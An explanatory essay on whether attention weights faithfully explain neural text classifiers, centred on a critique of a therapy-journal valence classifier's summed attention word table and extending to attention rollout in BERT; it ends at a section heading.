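# Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers that predict negative valence

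## How attention works in a text classifier, and what it means to explain a prediction

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. In mental-health research, classifiers sort therapy journals, interviews and social media posts by the feeling they express or by the writer's presumed condition. Most of these programs are neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to follow, so researchers have looked for ways to show which words led to a given result. One popular way uses attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that some networks compute for every word when making a prediction. According to *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026), most explainable methods for detecting depression still rely on attention weights or on linguistic features that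 researchers choose in advance.

*Hashtag Healthcare* (Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues, 2017) gives "I don't do well at parties, I'm not interesting", from an online therapy programme, as an example of a journal entry that human annotators labelled negative. Suppose that a classifier also predicts "negative", and that a display shades each word by its attention weight, with "not" darkest, "don't" lighter and the other words barely shaded. A therapist who sees this will probably conclude, perhaps correctly, that the classifier picked up the patient's self-criticism. But the shading shows numbers from the middle of a calculation, and what a reader can learn from it depends on how the calculation uses those numbers.

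### From words to a prediction

The form of attention discussed here comes from *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, in which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) built classifiers for restaurant, film and product reviews and for questions on Yahoo Answers. Shickel and colleagues based the attention layer of their journal classifier on this form of attention.

The network first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers (200 in the review classifiers). At this stage, "not" therefore has the same vector wherever it appears. Words that occurred five times or fewer in the data share a single "unknown word" vector, so the network cannot tell them apart.

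A recurrent network then moves through the text one word at a time, keeping a running vector called the state. Yang and colleagues used a type known as a gated recurrent unit, which updates its state by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new state, which the network computes from the current word and the previous state. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the gate zₜ is between 0 and 1. Where the gate is close to 0, the old state stays almost unchanged, and where it is close to 1, the candidate replaces the old state. One such network runs from left to right and another from right to left. A word's hidden state consists of the two networks' states at that word, joined end to end. From here on, hₜ refers to this combined state.

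In the party sentence, the left-to-right network has already processed "not" when it reaches "interesting", so the hidden state at "interesting" can carry something like "not interesting". The hidden state at "not" can carry the same, because the right-to-left network has already processed "interesting" when it reaches "not". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that every hidden state in such a model draws on the whole text, so an attention weight applies to a word in its context and not to the word alone. They also suspect that the hidden state may keep little of its own word, since training a network only to predict a label doesn't require it to preserve the input. A display that prints the weight on top of the word doesn't show how much the hidden state depends on the context.

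Attention comes next. The network gives each hidden state a score and converts the scores into weights:

uₜ = tanh(W hₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(uₜ · u) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · u)

The matrix W and the vector b transform the hidden state, and tanh maps each entry of the result to a value between −1 and 1. The vector u is the same for every text, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The score uₜ · u is high when uₜ, the transformed hidden state, points in the same direction as u. The second line is the softmax function, which makes all the scores positive and scales them to sum to 1. Researchers call this additive attention.

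For example, if "not" in the nine-word party sentence scores 3, "don't" scores 2 and each of the other seven words scores 0, the weights are about 0.58 for "not", 0.21 for "don't" and 0.03 for each remaining word. If all nine words had the same score, each would have a weight of about 0.11. A weight is a share of one text's total, so a word can gain weight simply because the other words score lower.

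Finally the network takes the weighted average of the hidden states and passes it to the output layer:

v = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

p = softmax(C v + c)

C and c are again learned, and p contains one probability for each label. The full model of Yang and colleagues applies the procedure twice, first to combine words into sentence vectors and then to combine those into a document vector. Shickel and colleagues used only the word level.

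The training data do not mark which words are important. Training starts u at random and adjusts it, along with W, b, C and all the other parameters, only to make the correct label more probable. Yang and colleagues nevertheless presented the weights as a source of insight into which words contribute to a decision, with some evidence. In restaurant reviews with the lowest rating, the weights on "good" cluster near the bottom of the range, and they move upwards as the rating rises. The weights on "bad" show the reverse pattern. The weights therefore respond to context in a sensible way, but the comparison did not test whether the predicted ratings would have changed without those words.

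### Valence as a label

Psychologists use "valence" to mean how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion or event is. In a text classifier, the word refers more narrowly to a label. In the therapy-journal study, annotators marked each entry as positive, negative, both or neither, and the majority decided the label. A classifier trained on such labels estimates how annotators would mark a new text.

Negative valence in this sense describes a piece of writing. The writer's mood may last for days, and a single entry may give little sign of it. A symptom is a particular complaint or behaviour that counts towards a disorder, such as sleeplessness or panic. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement about a pattern of symptoms, how long they have lasted and how much they disrupt the patient's life. A grieving person can write pages of negative sentences without having a disorder. Conversely, one entry in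 the study, labelled "both positive and negative", mentions chewed fingernails and skin picking, then breathing exercises that worked. A clinician might well record the skin picking as a symptom, but the label records only the entry's valence.

In the discussion of *Hashtag Healthcare*, Shickel and colleagues suggest that high negative affect in patients' writing points to elevated distress, depression or anxiety, and that regular swings between negative and positive may point to bipolar disorder. These are hypotheses about patients, and even a valence classifier that always agreed with its annotators would not test them.

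### Faithful and plausible explanations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that help people understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. The shaded sentence, or heat-map, fits that definition. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call this kind of explanation local because it concerns a single input, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Ranking words by adding up their weights across many journal entries is an attempt to build a global explanation from local ones, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters in one text may matter little overall, and vice versa.

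Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies the same terms to classifiers of legal texts.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a system that has an extra component, trained on reasons written by people, to write out a reason for each prediction. For the party sentence, it might produce "the writer feels socially inadequate". That would sound just as plausible if the classifier had reacted to the word "parties", since nothing ties the generated reason to the classifier's own calculation.

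An explanation can also look absurd and still describe the classifier accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of posts it had not seen in training. Their analysis traced one prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. These words are not a sensible reason to assign a text to atheism, but they were a good account of how the classifier made its prediction. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. A more sensible-looking explanation would have hidden the classifier's reliance on headers.

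So nobody can check faithfulness by judging whether a heat-map looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only its plausibility. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that a sentiment classifier's attention to emotionally charged words seems reasonable whether or not the prediction needs those words. A word list headed by "worried" and "anxious" would likewise seem reasonable either way. Faithfulness can, however, be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any simplified account of a complex model to fail on some inputs, and they would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

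Readers also bring their own assumptions to a highlighted text. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examined models that first select some words and then predict from those words alone, which would seem to guarantee a faithful highlight. They trained a separate network on only the positions of the selected words, not the words. On film reviews, it guessed one such model's decisions 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random guessing. A selection might therefore influence the output in a way no reader would think of, although the result does not prove that the model used the pattern of positions.

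People can misread even the shading. The user studies in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that word length and sentence length affect how important people judge a highlighted word to be. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) that the shading of adjacent words also affects this judgment. The participants in the 2022 studies were lay crowd-workers, so therapists may read the shading differently.

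### Leave-one-out, gradient and LIME scores

Attention is one of several ways to attach a number to a word. The most direct alternative is to delete the word and run the classifier again. If p(x) is the probability of "negative" for the whole text and p(x₋ₜ) the probability without word t, the leave-one-out score is

p(x) − p(x₋ₜ)

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied a version of this to sentiment classifiers, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word was erased. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them, such as "enjoying" in a negative review whose author kept thinking "i should be enjoying this".

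A gradient score measures a word's influence without deleting the word. It is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input vector changes very slightly. A common version is the length of the vector of derivatives, ‖∂p/∂eₜ‖, where eₜ is the input vector of word t. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compute a related quantity while holding the attention weights fixed, so it excludes any effect the word has by changing those weights.

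LIME is the method behind the newsgroup example. It makes many copies of a text, removes a random selection of words from each, runs the classifier on all of them and fits a simple linear model to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Each zⱼ is 1 if word j is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficient wⱼ is the word's LIME score. The method works without access to the classifier's internals, but its scores are only as good as the linear approximation.

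LIME coefficients, leave-one-out differences and some types of gradient score can be positive or negative. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word pushed the prediction towards a label or away from it. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) illustrate this with one review and a small sentiment classifier. Every method they tried gave "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and one gradient variant showed that its contribution was negative. Attention was the only method that ranked "popular" highest.

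### Three claims behind a highlighted word

When a display shades "not" in the party sentence, it means at minimum that the model put weight on this word. Anyone with the model and the text can verify that by printing αₜ. However, the weight multiplies a hidden state that also carries information from the rest of the sentence.

A reader may go further and conclude that the model's output depended on the word. This is a claim about what would happen if the input or the weights were different. Kadem and Zheng argue that observing the weights can suggest such a claim, but only an intervention, such as removing the word or altering its weight, can test it. Jain and Wallace give the example of a hostile film review in which the attention falls on "waste", making it tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the negative prediction. *AttentionDep* (2025), which describes a classifier of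 depression severity, acknowledges weak consensus on whether attention weights represent importance but still uses them to analyse the model's decisions.

Clinicians are interested in a third claim, that the word reflects the writer's state. For example, they may want to know whether "not" in this sentence expresses low self-worth, or whether "worried" in a journal is a sign of anxiety. Experiments on the classifier cannot establish this because the claim is about the patient, so the evidence has to come from interviews, questionnaires or the course of treatment. A prediction may depend heavily on "worried" because annotators tended to mark entries with that word as negative, even though the patient had written that her mother was worried about her. A phrase that is very informative about a patient may also get almost no weight if the classifier could reach the label without it.

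## The therapy-journal study and what its summed attention scores measure

TAO Connect is an online therapy programme for anxiety, depression and stress. Most of its patients are college students, who regularly write short journals and logs about their worries, moods and attempts to relax. In 2017 Shickel and colleagues trained a valence classifier on 3,872 of these responses, then added up its attention weights across many responses to find the most influential words.

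### The journals and their labels

*Self-Reflective Sentiment Analysis* (Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the journals in more detail. The researchers collected 4,021 responses that 342 patients submitted between April 2014 and November 2015. Responses averaged 39 words and ranged from two to 762. Both papers report identical annotator agreement figures, so the 2017 data probably come from the same collection. In 2017 the researchers discarded any response that received three different labels, which may explain why the 2017 total is smaller.

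Three annotators labelled the responses under the supervision of psychology faculty. The annotators were undergraduates according to the 2016 paper and graduates according to the 2017 one. The researchers split the usual "neutral" category into "both" and "neither" because psychologists have found that positive and negative feelings vary separately, so a person can have plenty of both or little of either. In the 2017 data, 63.5 per cent of responses were negative by majority vote, 14.3 per cent neither, 11.7 per cent both and 10.4 per cent positive. Shickel and colleagues say this imbalance arises because most people who seek therapy have negative thoughts.

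The annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.55. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. The figures in the 2016 paper make it possible to reconstruct the result. All three annotators agreed on 62 per cent of responses, and two of the three agreed on another 35 per cent. A two-to-one split contains one agreeing pair out of three, so P is about 0.62 + 0.35/3 = 0.737. Since every annotator used "negative" for more than half of the responses, random labels in the same proportions would already agree 41.4 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.737 − 0.414) / (1 − 0.414), or 0.55.

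Much of the disagreement concerned the less common labels. One annotator marked 402 responses as "neither" and another marked 954. The 2016 paper's example of "both positive and negative" is "I shouldn't have taken things so seriously", which annotators could easily label differently. The majority vote reduces the annotators' judgements to a single label, and training treats that label as certain.

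### The classifier and its accuracy

A few thousand short texts are not much for training a recurrent network, so Shickel and colleagues first trained theirs on 1.6 million tweets, which had been labelled positive or negative automatically according to their emoticons. They then replaced the network's one-output last layer with a layer that had four outputs, and continued training on the journals. The word vectors, the recurrent network and the attention layer started this second stage with the values learned from the tweets. The query vector u, which determines which words score highly, was therefore first adjusted to predict emoticons in tweets and only later to predict the annotators' labels.

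The researchers compared this network with a simple linear model (logistic regression on weighted word counts), the same kind of recurrent network trained only on the journals, and a network that borrowed only its word vectors from Twitter. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four.

| | Logistic regression | Network, journals only | Network, Twitter word vectors | Network, full transfer |
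|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Precision, negative | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Recall, negative | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Precision is the share of a model's "negative" predictions that match the annotators' label. Recall is the share of the responses labelled negative that the model also predicts to be negative. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

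The full-transfer network performed best overall, but was only three percentage points more accurate than logistic regression. Labelling every response "negative" would have been right 63.5 per cent of the time. The network was much less reliable on the rarer labels. Its precision for "both" was 0.47, so more than half of those predictions were wrong. Logistic regression found more of the negative responses, with a recall of 0.91 against 0.84. The network missed about one negative response in six, which matters if a therapy service wants to catch distressed patients. The precision of 0.92 also depends on how common negative entries are, and would probably be lower in a population that writes fewer of them.

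These figures may somewhat overstate how well the classifier performs on new patients. The 342 patients in the 2016 collection wrote about twelve responses each, and Shickel and colleagues split that data by response, assuming that a patient's responses are independent over time. The 2017 paper describes folds balanced by label and doesn't mention grouping by patient. If the same patient's entries appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could benefit from learning that person's habits of phrasing.

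### The word table and its proposed uses

To see which words the best network attended to, Shickel and colleagues ran it on test responses that were not used in training. They added up each word's attention weights over all its occurrences and divided by the sum of all attention weights. Their table gives these scores in ten-thousandths, so the top score, 446.1 for "worried", means that the word received about 4.5 per cent of all the attention in the test set. Next come "not" with 432.3, "anxious" with 310.9, "didnt" with 262.5, "uncomfortable" with 255.5 and "bad" with 221.7. Negations as a group score higher than any single emotion word. Words such as "didnt" have no apostrophe because punctuation was removed when the text was prepared.

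The table has one column for all classes together and four more for the responses the model predicted to be positive, negative, both or neither. Each column lists thirteen words. According to the caption, words of worry, anxiety and general negativity receive the most attention, and their presence is an "immediate indicator of negative valence". In the text, the researchers say the prominence of these words is to be expected in a therapy service.

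The researchers suggest many clinical uses for the classifier. It could flag entries that may be an early warning of suicide risk. It could also give patients immediate feedback, such as encouraging those whose writing stays negative to hold on and prompting those who are improving to savour the improvement. Patients thinking of leaving therapy too early might stay if they saw signs of progress. Therapists could use falling negative affect as a sign that a treatment works, and rising or unchanging negative affect as a reason to review it. They could also use the classifier to support or question an initial diagnosis, and to judge when therapy might end. Developers of online therapy could compare modules, or the order in which patients take them, by their effect on patients' writing.

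The study did not test any of these uses. According to its introduction, the Twitter-based model would also predict changes in patients' scores on established mental-health measures, and the caption of the accuracy table refers to "both experimental tasks", but the paper reports results only for valence. Predicting these changes accurately would have been the most direct evidence that the classifier's output is related to how patients are doing.

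Shickel and colleagues suggest that patients who distrust a therapist's feedback might believe a machine's because it seems more objective. They mention evidence that people readily accept personality assessments that appear objective, especially if the wording is fairly positive and general. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and it occurs even when the assessment has nothing to do with the person. So a patient's trust in the feedback doesn't show that the feedback is right.

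### What a summed attention score adds up

A word's summed attention depends on how often the word occurs as well as on the size of its weights. If a word w occurs n(w) times with an average weight of ᾱ(w), its summed attention is

S(w) = n(w) × ᾱ(w)

Suppose that in 1,000 journal entries "not" occurs 1,000 times with an average weight of 0.03, and "hopeless" occurs 30 times with an average weight of 0.6. The summed attention is 30 for "not" and 18 for "hopeless". Each entry's weights add up to 1, so the total attention is 1,000, and the scores in the published table's units are 300 and 180. "Not" ranks higher, although "hopeless" received twenty times as much weight per occurrence on average. In a 39-word entry, a weight of 0.03 is barely above the 0.026 each word would have if all weights were equal.

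This problem affects any method that sums word scores, whether or not the scores come from attention. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that a function word such as "the" can collect enough small, random scores to reach a high total. Dividing the total by the number of occurrences causes the opposite problem, because a word that appears once and happens to score highly goes to the top of the list.

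Mor and colleagues used a method called Anchor, which highlights a word if the prediction usually stays the same when Anchor keeps that word and randomly changes others. They proposed a score that rises with a word's share of all highlighted occurrences and falls with its share of all occurrences that were not highlighted. They then deleted the top-ranked words and measured how far the predicted probabilities fell. By this test, the score ranked more influential words at the top than simple sums or averages did.

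*LECTOR* (2025), which describes a program that finds the main topics of lecture slides, uses a simpler correction. The program adds up the attention that a topic's words receive from the other words on a slide. Because frequency strongly influences this sum, the program multiplies it by

k / (k + f)

where f is the frequency of the topic's words and k is a small constant between 0.0001 and 0.001. If k is 0.001, a word that makes up 1 per cent of all text keeps about 9 per cent of its score, while a word that makes up 0.01 per cent keeps about 91 per cent. This works well for lecture topics, which are rarely common words. In therapy journals it would push "not" far down the list just for being common, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. It would be better to publish the counts alongside the sums than to hide the effect of frequency in a correction.

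Text length also affects the weights. Since they add up to 1, the average weight in a text of T words is exactly 1/T. An appendix to *Linking Social Media Posts to News with Siamese Transformers* (2020) covers the case where every word's score is a random number between −1 and 1. Each additional word then adds about 1.18 to the softmax denominator on average, so a word's expected weight is smaller in a longer text.

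The effect can be large. A word with a score of 3 in a text where all other words score 0 has a weight of 0.83 if the text has five words, 0.35 if it has 39 and 0.09 if it has 200. One five-word entry therefore adds as much to the word's total as nine 200-word entries, although the word's score is the same in all of them.

This could inflate the totals of words that patients use in very short entries, such as a log that just names a feeling. Whether it did so for "worried" and "anxious" is unclear. Shickel and colleagues observed in 2016 that the most negative responses were often longer, although the correlation was weak. If so, the extra length may have slightly lowered the weights in negative entries.

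### "Worried", "not" and negative predictions

Because every text contributes exactly 1 to the total, the complete list of words for a class would add up to the share of texts that the model assigned to that class. The paper doesn't give this share for "negative", but its other figures allow an estimate. Annotators labelled 63.5 per cent of the responses negative, and the network found 84 per cent of them. These correct predictions made up 92 per cent of all its negative predictions, so the share of texts predicted negative was about

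0.635 × 0.84 / 0.92 = 0.58

The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for positive, 15 per cent for both and 17 per cent for neither. The four estimates add up to almost exactly 100 per cent, as they should.

A word whose attention was unrelated to the prediction would receive about 58 per cent of its attention in texts predicted negative. Readers can use the published scores to compare individual words with this base rate.

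| Word | Score, all texts | Score, texts predicted negative | Share in texts predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| worried | 446.1 | 441.4 | 99% |
| not | 432.3 | 389.3 | 90% |
| anxious | 310.9 | 302.0 | 97% |
| didnt | 262.5 | 237.6 | 91% |
| bad | 221.7 | 190.6 | 86% |
| but | 179.3 | at most 53.6 | at most 30% |

The table in *Hashtag Healthcare* gives no negative-class score for "but", though it can be at most 53.6, because 125.7 of the word's 179.3 points are in another class. "But" ranks seventh overall even though most of its attention fell in texts that the model did not predict to be negative, so a high rank in the all-classes column does not make a word a sign of negative valence. That column resembles the negative one largely because most of the predictions were negative.

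The average text predicted negative had about 68 times as much attention on "worried" as the average text with any other prediction. For "not", the ratio is between six and seven. Differences this large make it very unlikely that "worried" reached the top of the list through frequency alone, as "the" might.

"Worried" could reach 99 per cent in two ways. Patients may use the word almost only in negative entries, in which case the share would be about as high even if the model gave every word the same weight. Or they may use it in all kinds of entries, with the model giving it a large weight only in those it predicts to be negative. The share would reflect the patients' vocabulary in the first case and the classifier's attention in the second. The table doesn't show how often "worried" occurs in each class, so it can't distinguish the two. The patients' vocabulary must play some part, because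 TAO Connect asks them to keep logs specifically about anxiety and worries.

The columns are also based on the model's predictions, not the annotators' labels. If a classifier answered "negative" every time it saw "worried", even in "I was worried for nothing, it went great", all of the attention on "worried" would fall in texts predicted negative. The word would look like a perfect indicator because the classifier had misread entries like this one. About 8 per cent of the real network's negative predictions disagreed with the annotators, and the attention in those texts still counts towards the negative column.

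The caption's claim is about the *presence* of the words, so testing it would require knowing how many of the entries containing "worried" the annotators labelled negative. In their 2016 paper, Shickel and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the journals and listed the ten features that counted most towards each label. "Worried" and "stressed" were among the top features for the negative label, which suggests that these words help to predict the annotators' judgement. But the top features for the positive label included "not anxious", "no anxiety" and "no worries". The word "anxious" alone is therefore not an immediate indicator of either label, because the words next to it can reverse its meaning.

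A close association does not show that the network's prediction depended on "worried". Testing that would require intervening on the text or the weights.

### Two apparent errors in the table

The published table also seems to contain two mistakes, which Shickel and colleagues do not mention. Both are inferred from the printed numbers, and only the original output could confirm them.

Some words that should appear in the all-classes column are missing. The researchers divided every score by the same total, so a word's overall score should equal the sum of its scores in the four classes. For "bad", the two printed class scores add up to 221.3, close to its overall score of 221.7. "Better" has 137.8 points in one class and 18.0 in another, so its overall score should be at least 155.8. That would rank it eighth, between "but" and "stressed", but it is missing from the column. "Wont" has 98.5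 points in the negative class alone and should rank above "overwhelmed" (83.5) and "anxiety" (76.1). "Cant" has 83.4 and should also rank above "anxiety".

If the corrected column still had thirteen words, "better" and "wont" would replace "overwhelmed" and "anxiety", and "cant" would probably just miss the list. The column would then have two fewer words of distress and one word that usually expresses improvement. "Worried", "not" and "anxious" would still come first, but the classifier appears to attend almost entirely to distress partly because of the omission.

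The other apparent mistake is in the column headings. The table lists "strangers", "didnt", "not" and "situation" under "Positive", "better", "fine", "calm" and "great" under "Both", and "but", "down", "tried" and "bad" under "Neither". The paper's own example of a positive entry is "I am interesting and likable enough", but "interesting", "enough" and "likeable" (spelled differently) are all in the "Both" column.

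The feature lists in the 2016 paper suggest what happened. There, "calm", "great" and "better" count towards positive, "but", "okay" and "worry" towards both, and "work" towards neither. In the 2017 table, "calm", "great" and "better" have their highest scores under "Both", "okay" and "worry" appear under "Neither", and "work" appears under "Positive". All of this fits if three headings have changed places:

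| Printed heading | Probable class | Some of the words listed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Neither | strangers, situation, busy, work |
| Both | Positive | better, fine, calm, great |
| Neither | Both | but, tried, bad, okay |

The prominence of "but" fits this reading particularly well, since people often use it to join something good to something bad. The words in the negative column fit their heading, so the comparison with the 58 per cent base rate does not depend on this correction. But readers who relied on the printed headings would conclude that "strangers" and "didnt" are the model's main signs of positive feeling.

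### What such a table should report

Publishing a few more numbers for each word would resolve most of these uncertainties. The most basic are how often the word occurs, how many texts contain it, and how many patients used it. Forty occurrences from one patient who worries about most things are much weaker evidence than one occurrence from each of forty patients.

The average weight per occurrence should appear next to the count, so that readers can see whether a high total comes from frequent use or from large weights. Because short texts inflate weights, multiplying each weight by the number of words in its text before averaging would help. A result of 1 would then mean that the word gets an equal share of attention on average, and a result of 5 would mean that it gets five times that share, whatever the length of the text. An average can still hide wide variation. Yang and colleagues'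 plots for "good" and "bad" show that the same word could have almost any weight between 0 and 1.

The table should give the share of a word's attention that falls in each class and the share of all texts in that class. "Worried, 99 per cent, against a base rate of 58 per cent" is much easier to interpret than "441.4". Researchers should report the shares by both the model's prediction and the annotators' label, because the difference would show where the model attends to a word and misclassifies the entry. They should also report how many times the word occurs in each class, to show how much of a high share comes simply from patients using the word more often in that class.

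Finally, the scores need margins of error, and the bootstrap is a standard way to get them. The researcher draws texts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the whole table. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of a word's scores form an interval that shows how much its score depends on which texts are in the test set. Patients in this programme wrote about twelve responses each, and one person's entries tend to resemble each other, so it would be safer to draw patients at random and include all of each patient's texts.

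Some of the published scores would probably fail this test. "Strife" has 8.3 points in its column. The caption does not give the size of the test set, but if it was one of the five folds, it had about 774 texts, and 8.3 ten-thousandths of their attention is 0.64. A single entry in which "strife" had a weight of 0.64 would be enough to put the word on the list. About 37 per cent of the bootstrap samples would omit that entry, and "strife" would score zero in them. Even if the test set was all 3,872 responses, four occurrences could account for the score. "Worried", by contrast, must occur at least 35 times in a single fold to reach its total, because no weight can exceed 1.

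A simpler model would also be a useful comparison. In *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text*, Shickel, Siegel and colleagues (2019) used TAO Connect journals to detect irrational patterns of thought, such as expecting a catastrophe. Logistic regression did better than recurrent networks on this task, and they attribute this partly to the small amount of data. For a separate collection of crowdsourced texts, they took their lists of characteristic words directly from the model's coefficients. A coefficient is positive or negative and applies the same way to every text, so nothing needs to be added up.

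The group later used larger networks to predict valence. In *Automated Emotional Valence Prediction in Mental Health Text via Deep Transfer Learning* (2020), Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues obtained their best results on the four labels with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text. BERT computes many sets of attention weights for each text instead of one, so anyone who wants a list like the 2017 table must first decide which sets to add up.

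## Attention and emotion words in transformers and mental-health classifiers

BERT, which the therapy-journal group used to predict valence in 2020, is a transformer. Transformers update the vectors of all words at once and use attention in every layer to pass information between them, so no word has a single attention weight.

### A table of weights for every head

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a classification token at the beginning and a separator token at the end. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head turns every token's vector into three new vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v, and then computes

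αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight αᵢⱼ sets how much the value at position j counts in the head's output at position i. The weights form a table with a row and a column for every token, and each row sums to 1. In the journal classifier, one fixed query scored all the words. In a transformer every position has its own query, so "anxious" can have a large weight in one row and almost none in the next.

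Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and so produces 144 such tables for each text. A 39-word journal entry with no split words becomes 41 tokens, so each table holds 1,681 weights and the whole network computes 242,064. BERT split about 8 per cent of the words in their data. For each split word, Clark and colleagues added up the weights its pieces received and averaged the pieces' rows.

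A BERT-type classifier normally makes its prediction using only the classification token's vector from the last layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula as p = softmax(W h + b), where h is that vector. Each layer adds the heads' output to the existing vectors instead of replacing them (a residual connection), then transforms each vector separately in a feed-forward network. The attention tables include neither step.

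### From many tables to one score per word

An obvious score for a word is its weight in the classification token's last-layer attention row, since only that token's final vector reaches the output. But by that layer, the vector at the position of "interesting" has repeatedly taken in information from the rest of the sentence. The row may also be nearly uniform. Clark and colleagues found that in BERT, before any training for a specific task, its average entropy was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even split among about 49 tokens.

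The last layer still has 12 such rows, one per head. Most researchers average them, but an average can hide a specialised head. If one head gives "not" a weight of 0.80 and the other 11 give it 0.02, the average is 0.085. Taking the maximum keeps the 0.80, but the scores no longer sum to 1, and a word can rank first because of a single head that has no influence on the prediction.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back through all the layers to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer and mixes the resulting table W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection. It then multiplies the tables together from the bottom layer up:

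Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

Rₗ = Aₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₁ = A₁

Suppose a two-layer network has three tokens: the classification token, "not" and "interesting". In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.8 of its attention to "interesting" and 0.2 to "not". In the first layer, "interesting" gives 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. Rollout gives "not" a score of 0.26, "interesting" 0.24 and the classification token 0.50. The classification token's second-layer attention alone would rank "interesting" far ahead of "not".

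Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the top layer. They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the prediction. They also computed gradient scores for this model and for a compact version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the average rank correlations for the last layer.

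| Task and comparison score | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, word replaced | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradient | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film-review sentiment, gradient | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout clearly helped on the grammar task, where one noun usually decides the answer. On sentiment, the task closest to valence, all three scores were almost unrelated to the gradient scores, although the comparison covered only 100 texts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout produces the same scores whichever class has the highest output, so it can't identify the evidence for "negative".

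Layer-wise Attention Tracing, or LAT, works in the opposite direction. Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, designed it for transformers with an extra attention layer on top, which combines the final vectors with one weight cᵢ per position, much as the journal classifier does. LAT starts with a total attention of 1 and passes it down:

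Aₕᴸ⁺¹(i) = cᵢ

Aₕˡ(i) = Σⱼ αₕˡ(j, i) Aₕˡ⁺¹(j)

A(i) = Σₕ Aₕ¹(i)

Here L is the number of layers, and αₕˡ(j, i) is the attention weight from position j to position i in head h of layer l. The equations pass each position's attention down to the positions it attended to, and the last line sums over the heads.

LAT leaves out the residual connections and the feed-forward networks. If the top layer in the three-token example gives 0.8 to "interesting" and 0.2 to "not", and the layer below is unchanged, LAT assigns 0.84 to "not" and 0.16 to "interesting". Depending on the method, the same weights can strongly favor either word or split almost evenly between them. LAT also follows each head separately from top to bottom, although the feed-forward networks mix the heads' outputs after every layer. Abnar and Zuidema point out that an analysis of single heads would have to account for this mixing.

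### Attention sinks

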